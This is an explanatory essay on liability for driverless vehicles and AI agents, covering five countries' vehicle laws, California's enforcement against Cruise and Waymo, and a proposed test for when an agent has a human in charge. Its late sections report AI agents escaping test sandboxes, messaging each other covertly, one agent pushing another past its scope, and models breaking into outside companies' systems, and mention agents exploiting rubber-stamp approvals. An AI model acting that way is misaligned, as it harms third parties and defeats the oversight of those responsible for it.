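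In *Keeping the Automated Driving System safe when it is on-road*, the National Transport Commission, which advises Australian governments, explains that the ADSE would have to ensure its system's safety over the system's "design life". More detailed duties, such as those on recalls and reporting, would support this general duty. The general duty should produce similar results to the ASDE's, although it leaves a question about vehicles still in use after the design life ends.

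It is less clear how a company will know it is an ADSE. The law firm Dentons' *Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by Tanenblatt, Dorman and colleagues, says an organisation's status depends on whether it has enough influence over safety-critical decisions, and advises fleet operators and remote-monitoring firms to check whether they qualify. This test catches companies that try to avoid responsibility by using a subsidiary, but it could also leave a company unsure of its duties until after a crash, unless the entry on the register settles its status.

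Australia's states and territories are responsible for compensation, and each has its own injury insurance scheme. Some schemes, such as Victoria's, pay regardless of fault. The National Transport Commission developed a reform to give people hurt by an automated vehicle the same level of care and compensation as people hurt by a human driver.

As of early December 2026, none of this appears to be law. The department says that current laws do not allow automated vehicles on public roads except in trials. The safety law was once due by 2026, according to Tanenblatt and colleagues. On 21 November 2025, federal, state and territory ministers changed the plan and agreed to allow "conditional deployment" in select locations from 2027, with the full national system to follow as soon as practical (Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting, 2025). The communiqué of their May 2026 meeting did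 not mention automated vehicles.

Tesla told a parliamentary inquiry that Australia's full law was expected in 2029, according to Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026). Tesla was arguing for faster progress and had reason to stress the delay. The date is still plausible, because eight states and territories must also change their own road rules, and the technical standard will adopt a United Nations regulation that countries agreed only in June 2026.

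### The answers side by side

The Australian row shows the planned law, and the British row the 2024 Act once it is fully in force.

| | Named in advance | Watches the vehicle | Pays the injured person first | Can face punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Manufacturer and keeper | Human technical supervisor | Keeper's insurer | Individuals at fault; companies by fine |
| France | Organiser of the service | Authorised remote worker | Vehicle's insurer | Manufacturer for killing or injury; others for their own fault |
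| Japan | Permit holder and supervisor | Supervisor, remote or aboard | Insurer of whoever runs the vehicle | Supervisor and permit holder |
| Australia | ADSE | ADSE must keep the system safe | State or territory injury scheme | ADSE |
| Britain | ASDE and licensed operator | Licensed operator | Vehicle's insurer | ASDE and licensed operator, mostly by regulatory sanctions |

### One collision in five countries

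Suppose a town's bus company runs a driverless shuttle that it bought from a manufacturer. A camera begins to fail, and the shuttle sends a warning to the control room. The woman on duty is dealing with another vehicle and lets the shuttle carry on. Three minutes later the shuttle fails to detect a man crossing the road, hits him and breaks his hip. He stepped out without looking, and a court would put his share of the blame at 25%.

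In Germany, the bus company's insurer pays the injured pedestrian, less a quarter for his own carelessness. The company can't use the camera fault as a defence, because such faults are part of the risk of running the vehicle. A British insurer would pay on much the same terms under the 2018 Act. In France, he receives full compensation for the injury, because stepping out without looking falls well short of inexcusable fault. In Japan, the bus company has no defence because the camera was faulty. Its compulsory insurance covers up to ¥1.2 million for the injury, with no reduction at this level of blame, and the company or its voluntary insurance must cover the rest, less his share. In Australia, the amount would depend on the state. He doesn't have to explain why the software failed to detect him in any of these countries, at least to get the first payment.

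Punishment varies more among the four countries. A German prosecutor might charge the woman supervising the shuttle from the control room with negligently causing injury. She could reasonably answer that the shuttle should not have needed her, because German law requires the vehicle itself to stop safely when a fault impairs its self-driving function. The prosecutor may still be tempted to charge her, because showing that she missed a warning would be much easier than proving what went wrong inside the shuttle and which engineer was careless.

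A French prosecutor could prosecute the manufacturer as a company without first finding a guilty engineer. The manufacturer would probably argue that the failing camera put the shuttle outside its conditions of use. If that were correct, L123-2 would not apply, and the prosecutor would have to use the general criminal law against the manufacturer, the bus company or the woman. But a system that keeps driving outside its conditions of use appears to have a design fault, so the argument might not help the manufacturer for long.

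The woman is more exposed to liability in Japan than in Germany, because the Japanese Act expressly requires the supervisor to end the operation when the system is not working properly. She could argue that a single warning did not show a malfunction, or that nobody could deal with two vehicles at once. The second argument would shift responsibility towards the permit holder, whose plan set the staffing, and the commission could suspend the permit on that ground.

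Britain would prosecute nobody for the driving, but the ASDE could face a notice because the software drove on with a bad camera, and the licensed operator could face one because the control room ignored the warning. Under Australia's plan, the new regulator would examine whether the ADSE had kept the system safe, including why the warning did not stop the shuttle. Until that law exists, the shuttle could run only as a trial, and the terms of the permit would matter most.

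### Company, keeper or individual

The keeper is the easiest party to find. Every vehicle has a number plate, the keeper already has insurance, and victims have made claims this way for decades, so Germany needed no new compensation system for driverless vehicles. The weakness of holding the keeper liable is that the keeper can repair a camera but cannot rewrite the software. The keeper's insurer is supposed to recover the cost from the manufacturer, but the Bundestag's research service found that such claims are slow and often fail, because the insurer cannot prove a specific breach and has limited access to the data. When a claim fails, the cost stays in the keeper's premiums. The operator of 500 shuttles might use its buying power to demand better software, but the owner of one car could not.

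A revised EU product liability directive will soon shift some of this cost. It explicitly treats software as a product and makes defects in technically complex systems easier to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. Germany's version was still a ministry draft in May.

The main advantage of the ASDE and the ADSE over a keeper is that a named company can fix a fault in every vehicle at once, and can do so before anyone is hurt. Both depend on a regulator that can judge whether the company is competent and solvent, and on rules that take years to write. Germany and Japan extended existing laws and had rules in force sooner. France's approach falls between these two. The manufacturer is easy to identify and can change the design, but L123-2 applies only after an injury, and it may make the wrong company answerable if another firm wrote the driving software.

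Unlike a registered company, a human supervisor can stop a shuttle within seconds, speak to frightened passengers or tell an ambulance where to go. A personal duty may also make the supervisor more willing to take a vehicle out of service when managers want it running. But the supervisor did not design the shuttle and usually does not decide how many vehicles one person has to handle. The job closely fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Most supervisors would also be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause, which is why Germany makes the vehicle's keeper insure them.

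The German and Japanese laws suggest that supervisors should be given specific tasks and punished only for failing at those. Japan's duty to stop a malfunctioning vehicle is specific enough to train for, but it becomes unfair if the permit holder gives one supervisor too many vehicles. Britain avoids much of this problem by placing the duty to respond on the licensed operator, so the company that saves money by understaffing the control room also faces the fine.

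## California's record of enforcing permits against robotaxi companies

Robotaxis with nobody in the driving seat have carried paying passengers in California since 2022. The state's regulators have already had to act against large companies twice, using the kind of powers that British ministers are still preparing.

### Two agencies and one permit holder

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may use public roads without a driver. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (running vehicles outside a test programme). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. CPUC staff (2026) wrote in an August letter approving a Waymo filing that the commission's rules on carrying passengers and charging fares build on the DMV's permits. A robotaxi company needs both agencies' approval.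 CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the DMV enlarged Waymo's territory in November 2025, but the company still needed the CPUC's approval to serve San Diego.

The California DMV issues its permits to the "manufacturer", which can be a company like Waymo that fits its driving system to cars other companies build. The deployment rules in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* require the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles obey traffic law except where breaking it is safer. The manufacturer must also update the software, monitor the vehicles, provide remote support and show that it can pay court judgments after crashes. California therefore gives one company most of the duties that Britain divides between the ASDE and the licensed operator.

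The DMV adopted these rules on 28 April 2026. An applicant must now submit a safety case. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars. The DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", which is even less specific than Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

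Until this year the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also cut the size of a fleet, limit where or when the vehicles run, or require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but can act at once if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can then demand a hearing within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or one of its own officers conducts the hearing, whereas a British ASDE would appeal to a tribunal.

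### A notice without a fine

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. If the officer has stopped the car, they can leave the notice with the registration and insurance papers. The company must send it to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The DMV can then demand video and sensor data. In its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the DMV warns that it could restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that fails to pass on a notice.

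A robotaxi's traffic violation carries no set penalty. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, contrasted this with a human driver's ticket, which brings a fine and can eventually lead to the loss of a licence. It was unclear what the DMV would do with the notices police issue for these violations. The briefing also said that the police did not have to send the DMV a copy. The adopted rules do require one when the officer has not stopped the car. After a traffic stop, the DMV still relies on the company to report itself, and having the police send a copy in those cases too would be an inexpensive improvement.

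Other new rules deal with stranded cars. When a power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. They must also direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. British ministers could copy these time limits into the rules for licensed operators.

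### Cruise before the crash

Before 2026, the DMV had taken permits from only two companies. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. A tiny rounding error had made the car's software shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The company corrected the code at once, but the DMV later let it resume testing only with a safety driver.

The other was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). In August 2023 the CPUC allowed it to expand to a 24-hour commercial service in San Francisco. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency workers and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV thought suspension too drastic and instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

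### The collision and the missing footage

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise briefed regulators the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise played ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. The CPUC did not get it until 19 October. Cruise's early written reports to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also left out the dragging.

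Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full recording but had trouble with their internet connection. Even by the firm's more favourable account, people at Cruise knew the car had dragged a woman along the road and chose to rely on the video instead of describing what happened. The firm did not find that they had intended to deceive anyone, but it criticised Cruise's leadership and its adversarial attitude to regulators.

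On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days later the company stopped driverless operations throughout the United States, although California had no power over its cars in other states.

### What the crash cost and what the silence cost

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because of the driving error, to change how they behaved after a collision. It also settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports.

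All three of the later government penalties concerned disclosure:

- In June 2024 the CPUC approved a $112,500 settlement over the information Cruise had withheld.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

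The suspension is harder to attribute to one cause, because the DMV gave two reasons for it: the cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV knew about the crash for three weeks before it acted, which suggests that the missing footage mattered a great deal. But the footage also showed the most alarming part of the car's behaviour, the dragging. If Cruise had described it on the first morning, the DMV might still have suspended the permits, perhaps sooner, and might have restored them once Cruise had corrected the software. In Britain, the same omission could be a crime under the 2024 Act's information offences.

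Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California. Its chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December 2023. GM had put more than $10 billion into the robotaxi business but stopped funding it in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It kept the technology for driver assistance in its own cars. GM had kept the business going for more than a year after the suspension, so the suspension was not the only cause of Cruise's end, but it removed Cruise's main market while Waymo kept expanding there.

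### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026, it paused freeway rides nationwide after its cars drove into active construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a federal recall notice in June described more than a dozen such cases. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the recall covered 3,871 vehicles and quotes Waymo describing the pause as voluntary. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

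On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car moved to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways under both the deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed an imminent hazard because they kept entering construction zones despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes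 and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV set no timetable and does not appear to have lifted the ban by early December.

Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and kept running driverless cars on city streets, where the company says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

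### How much force a permit has

Cruise's three government penalties came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for GM, but losing the permits ended Cruise's San Francisco business overnight. The DMV could act without proving negligence or waiting for a court, and in Waymo's case without waiting for an injury. Its orders also led both companies to stop the same kind of driving in states where the DMV has no authority, possibly because their cars there ran similar software or because the companies feared lawsuits, other regulators or bad publicity.

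The DMV's power to impose narrower restrictions in 2026 probably makes it readier to act. In 2023 it could only ask Cruise to cooperate voluntarily or shut it down. In 2026 it could bar Waymo from freeways within a week of the incidents and leave most of its passengers with a service. A British minister could do much the same by varying an authorisation to exclude motorways. But a company can tolerate a narrow restriction for a long time, especially if the banned roads bring in little of its revenue.

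The Waymo case also shows that pressure on a company does not guarantee a technical solution. Waymo had paused its freeway service, recalled its cars and changed their software, but the cars still drove into another closure. The DMV had let the service resume after measures that proved inadequate. Its second decision will need better evidence, such as repeated tests on closures that Waymo has not seen in advance.

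### Waymo's safety record

Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. These figures update research that the Department for Transport cited in its draft safety principles. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period by applying the average human crash rate to the distance its cars drove. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer of the most serious crashes than average drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of about 58.

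The figures come from the company, but independent research also found fewer crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the study used 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

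Neither comparison is good evidence about freeways. The IIHS data ended before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, and most of Waymo's own miles probably came from other roads. The cars could have a low average crash rate and still have a serious weakness at construction closures, particularly if they have been lucky enough not to hit anyone. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may reveal little about the current cars.

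These figures also can't show that licensing made the cars safe, because they compare Waymo with human drivers. A test of licensing would compare similar robotaxis with and without a permit system. Arizona offers the closest comparison, because it lets driverless cars operate without California's staged permits. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. San Francisco is a very different place to drive, so this gap doesn't show that permits are useless. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable might also explain part of it. And if California's demands led Waymo to improve its software, passengers in Phoenix would benefit too.

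Waymo had other reasons to be careful, including federal recalls, lawsuits and what it had seen happen to Cruise. The later figures also reflect a selection effect, because they describe the company that remained after California removed Cruise from the road. A better test of the DMV's influence would compare how often Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones, per freeway mile, before and after each intervention. Outsiders cannot yet make this comparison because Waymo publishes its mileage by city, not by type of road.

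## When an AI agent has no user in charge

An AI agent has no driving seat, so there is no obvious place to look for the person who should take over. The same software can run while someone reads every step or after the person who started it has gone to bed. For agents, the 2024 Act's distinction between its two modes therefore has to depend on the human's situation.

A workable test is that an agent has a user in charge while at least one human can follow what it is doing, can stop it in time to prevent harm, and is expected by others to do so. Otherwise, it has no user in charge. No legislature has adopted this test, but it keeps the main idea of the vehicle scheme, that a person should answer for a machine only if they had a fair chance to control it.

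A person is following an agent if they can understand the situation from what they can see when the agent asks for a decision or raises an alarm. A log of 10,000 commands does not help someone who cannot tell which one matters. The person does not have to watch the agent constantly, just as a car's user-in-charge does not have to watch the road.

How much time is enough depends on the action. A traveller may have a day to cancel a hotel booking, but nobody can recall an email once it has gone out. Agents can often wait for their users. An agent can usually hold a payment until Monday morning, whereas a car travelling at 70 miles an hour cannot simply stop in its lane until its user is ready.

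The expectation has to fall on a particular person, so a technician who happens to have the password to a server is not in charge of every agent running on it. A deployer might abuse this part of the test by requiring customers in its terms to supervise the agent at all times. The other two parts limit this abuse, because a contract clause does not enable a customer to understand or stop an agent. Without those parts, the customer would become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

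The test applies to a period of activity, not to a product. The same car can have both kinds of feature, and the same agent can have a user in charge at 4 p.m. but not at midnight.

A user in charge of an agent is not automatically liable for what it does. The user might answer for ignoring a clear request to step in, as a car's user-in-charge might after a transition demand expires, but not for everything the agent did before the request. A person who directs each step is more like a driver and has less excuse.

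### Five roles and five levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) had already proposed grading agents by how much they involve their users, with five levels named after the user's role. They illustrated every level with the same agent, asked to explain how generative AI had affected the American economy. At level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at level 5 the agent produces the whole report alone. The last column below applies the three-part test to the five user roles.

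| Level and role | What the user does | Is the user in charge? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | Yes |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Yes, while present |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over | Usually |
| 4. Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent for an important action | Depends on the requests |
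| 5. Observer | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | Rarely |

The two approaches can give different answers because the levels describe how a developer designed the agent. For example, a collaborator who goes to bed while the agent keeps working is no longer in charge of it. An observer could be in charge of a level 5 agent if her employer pays her to read the log and press the switch, and the agent works slowly enough for her to keep up.

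Feng and colleagues argued that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before every action. If they are right, a developer cannot avoid responsibility for an unsupervised agent by arguing that powerful systems inevitably run without supervision.

They also proposed "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. The certificate resembles a vehicle authorisation, which specifies a feature's mode and permitted places. To determine the level, evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add more human involvement in each round until it completed its tasks. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but it would not necessarily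 reveal an agent that succeeds alone by doing something its user would have forbidden.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by the European think tank Interface, published in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, links liability to an agent's level of autonomy, using the British Act as a model. Its five levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can reach. At levels 1 and 2 the user remains largely liable, and at level 5 developers bear more of the liability because users have little control. The brief is inconsistent about where the shift begins. In the summary, responsibility starts to move at level 3, but in the main text users stay in charge through level 3 and liability moves away from them only at level 4.

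Interface also misdescribed the Act. It wrote that once a car is driving itself, the manufacturer or software developer is "directly liable for offences" resulting from the driving. Under the Act, liability for those offences does not pass to anyone else, and the ASDE faces regulatory sanctions instead. Interface also wrote that users are liable when they are "in charge", but the Act uses that phrase for the person it protects. The Act also sorts vehicle features into two modes rather than assigning vehicles to levels.

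With these corrections, the British example gives less support to moving fault from users to developers as autonomy rises, and more to naming a company that answers to a regulator and to insurance that pays the victim first, which Interface also recommended.

The brief is better on the risk of letting users off too easily. If less control always meant less liability, people might carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents they could find. The three-part test would create the same temptation if a user could escape all responsibility by going to sleep. It should therefore determine only who answers for supervising the agent. The user still chose the agent, gave it a budget and decided what it could access. The 2024 Act likewise does not protect someone who switches on a motorway feature and climbs into the back. Interface added that users need to choose agents with particular care because,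 unlike authorised vehicles, agents have no official assurance of safety.

### From the approved step to the abandoned agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a shop's website, and the agent shows her each change and waits for her approval. She is in charge because she can follow the work and stop it, and her employer expects her to do both. She is closer to a driver than to a car's user-in-charge, since nothing happens until she agrees.

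Her position is weaker if one of the steps runs a script and the screen shows only its name. She approves, and the script deletes the shop's customer records. If the script was 20 lines long and one click away, she could have read it but didn't. If it was 5,000 lines long and the deployer had supplied it as a standard tool, she had no realistic way to check it, and she was not in charge of that step.

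A colleague's agent asks for approval 400 times in an eight-hour day. Even if he did nothing else, he would have 72 seconds for each request. By the afternoon he is clicking "approve" within two seconds. He can still stop the agent, and his employer still expects him to, but he can no longer follow what it is doing. Feng and colleagues identified this kind of rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4. They also suggested that a misaligned agent could exploit it by gradually leading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

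This need not reward the colleague for not reading if we ask what a competent and careful person could have done in his place. Someone who gets three clear warnings a day and ignores them is careless, and remains in charge. If no careful person could have kept up with 400 requests, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the requests or decided that one person should handle them all. The deployer could let the agent make harmless edits freely and ask only about the few actions that nobody can undo. The colleague would then be in charge of those few actions, and nobody would be in charge of the rest. This would be more honest than having him click through 400 requests, and probably safer.

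The overnight purchasing agent is a simpler case. At 11 p.m. a restaurant owner tells an agent to restock the kitchen for up to £3,000, and goes to bed. At 2 a.m. it misreads a pack size and orders 60 cases of cream instead of 60 pots. The supplier's van leaves at five, and the owner wakes at seven. She could easily have understood the mistake and cancelled the order if she had been awake, but nobody expected her to stay up, so the agent had no user in charge. Neither did the agent that sold the clock.

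The deployer could have the agent phone the owner before any unusual order. If she had agreed to be on call, the call would work like a transition demand, and she would need enough time to wake up and understand the question. Holding the order until breakfast would usually be better, since a late cream delivery would do little harm. An agent bidding in an auction that closes at 3 a.m. cannot wait, so its user has to rely on limits set beforehand. The £3,000 cap is one such limit, and the owner is responsible for choosing it even though she is not responsible for supervising each purchase.

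Agents can also create or call on other agents. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever first requests an agent's services, whether human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, becoming that agent's user. This definition works for engineering but not for deciding who should answer for the agent, because the law cannot hold the chatbot liable, so anyone applying the test has to look further up the chain of requests for a human.

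Suppose a travel company's booking agent creates 20 sub-agents to negotiate with hotels, and one of them sends a customer's passport details to the wrong hotel. An employee watching the main agent was in charge of that sub-agent only if her screen showed what it was doing and her stop button could stop it too. If the button stops only the main agent, she is in charge of that agent, but the 20 sub-agents have no user in charge. The main agent's approval of a sub-agent's action does not change this, because no human made the decision. Interface warned that this kind of delegation greatly increases the number of parties who might be connected to a harm, particularly when the agents come from different developers.

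An agent may also outlast its customer. Suppose a small charity pays two years in advance for an agent that answers emails and renews subscriptions, but closes after eight months. The agent keeps answering emails, but everyone who was supposed to read its messages has left. If it runs on the deployer's servers, the deployer can probably still stop it, but may not know there is a reason to. If a volunteer installed it on a rented server using a model that anyone can download, there may be no deployer.

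A driverless taxi is less likely to be left with nobody responsible for it, because its authorisation requires an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) at all times and its journeys require a licensed operator. The simplest protection for AI agents is an expiry date. An agent that shuts down unless a human renews it every month could run with nobody in charge for a few weeks, but not for 16 months.

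### A model that acts outside its developer's own test

The hardest case has no customer in it. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to stay inside isolated computers reached the internet during training and testing, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

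- 12 May: An agent in a training run left a message for other agents, although the company had not enabled communication between them.
- Late May: An internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access.
- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy agent activity caused an internal service to fail. It made repairs and resumed the tests.
- 11 and 12 July: Agents got into Hugging Face's systems and extended their access.
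- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly.
- 19 July: A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure the most the models could do in a cyber attack. It described the models as fixated on finding the answers to a test. In August it added that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July had not understood what the messages between agents meant. It called the episode a "warning shot" and accepted that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also reported that the agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

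According to OpenAI, an agent paused after recognising that its assignment did not extend to an outside company's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. This bears directly on the test for a user in charge because, although the first agent paused at a sensible point, the approval came from other software and no human knew there was a decision to make.

OpenAI surely expected its staff to oversee their own experiment, and they did shut it down once they understood what was happening. But the alert came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and by then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its side. The agents had no user in charge because nobody at OpenAI was following them closely enough to stop them in time, which can happen even at a company with many capable employees.

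OpenAI is easy to identify as the answerable company here, because it was the developer, the deployer and the user. But many duties begin only when a company sells a product or puts it into use, and this was a test. Something similar happened at Anthropic, which disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

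### California's lawsuit

American states responded first. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers. The coalition said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype never meant for release. Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

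California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), says Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about safety and endangered it by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance. The complaint covers the testing of models as well as their development, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

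*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes further allegations from the complaint. California claims that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. California also claims that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

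OpenAI has conceded only some of this. It accepts that its models attacked Hugging Face, that it had reduced their safeguards and that a team saw warning signs in May. It has not accepted that it deceived anyone or obstructed the investigation. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and to its stronger safeguards. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

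The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count differently, for example by the number of people misled. Bonta has also asked for an order changing how OpenAI works and for any profits from the practices in question. Those requests could affect OpenAI much more than the penalties, just as losing a permit affected Cruise more than its fines did.

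The public nuisance claim is interesting for agents generally because it does not depend on a customer, a sale or a licence. California says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's record of what its team saw in late May will probably be important evidence on that point, although seeing a few odd messages is not the same as foreseeing an attack on another company.

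### Europe and the research exemption

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

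On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. The Commission has not confirmed this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

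Whether the EU AI Act applies at all is disputed. According to its introductory text, the Act should not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. It separately excludes models that exist solely for scientific research. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the summer's tests. OpenAI described the main model as an internal prototype, which supports their view.

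Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that the Act can apply once a company releases a system internally, even if nobody outside ever uses it. That argument would be strong if OpenAI's staff had been using the prototype for everyday work, but it is weaker for a model that the company was only testing. The case for applying the Act is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI contrasted with the "pre-release" prototype. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol had copied some private data from Hugging Face, and if the model was already on sale in the EU, it did so after reaching the market.

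The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act's rules on such testing seem to be written for planned trials with human participants rather than for an escape. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission might find it easier to enforce its requests for information. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers can by itself lead to a fine. Nobody has reported that either company has done so.

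The case for exempting research is good as long as an experiment can harm only the company that runs it. It is much weaker once a model acts on the computers of a company that has not agreed to take part, as Hugging Face had not. British vehicle law sets a sensible boundary. A carmaker can test a driverless car on a closed track without an authorisation, but if the car leaves the track, road law applies and the carmaker could face the section 53 offence. An exemption for AI tests could likewise apply only inside the test environment.

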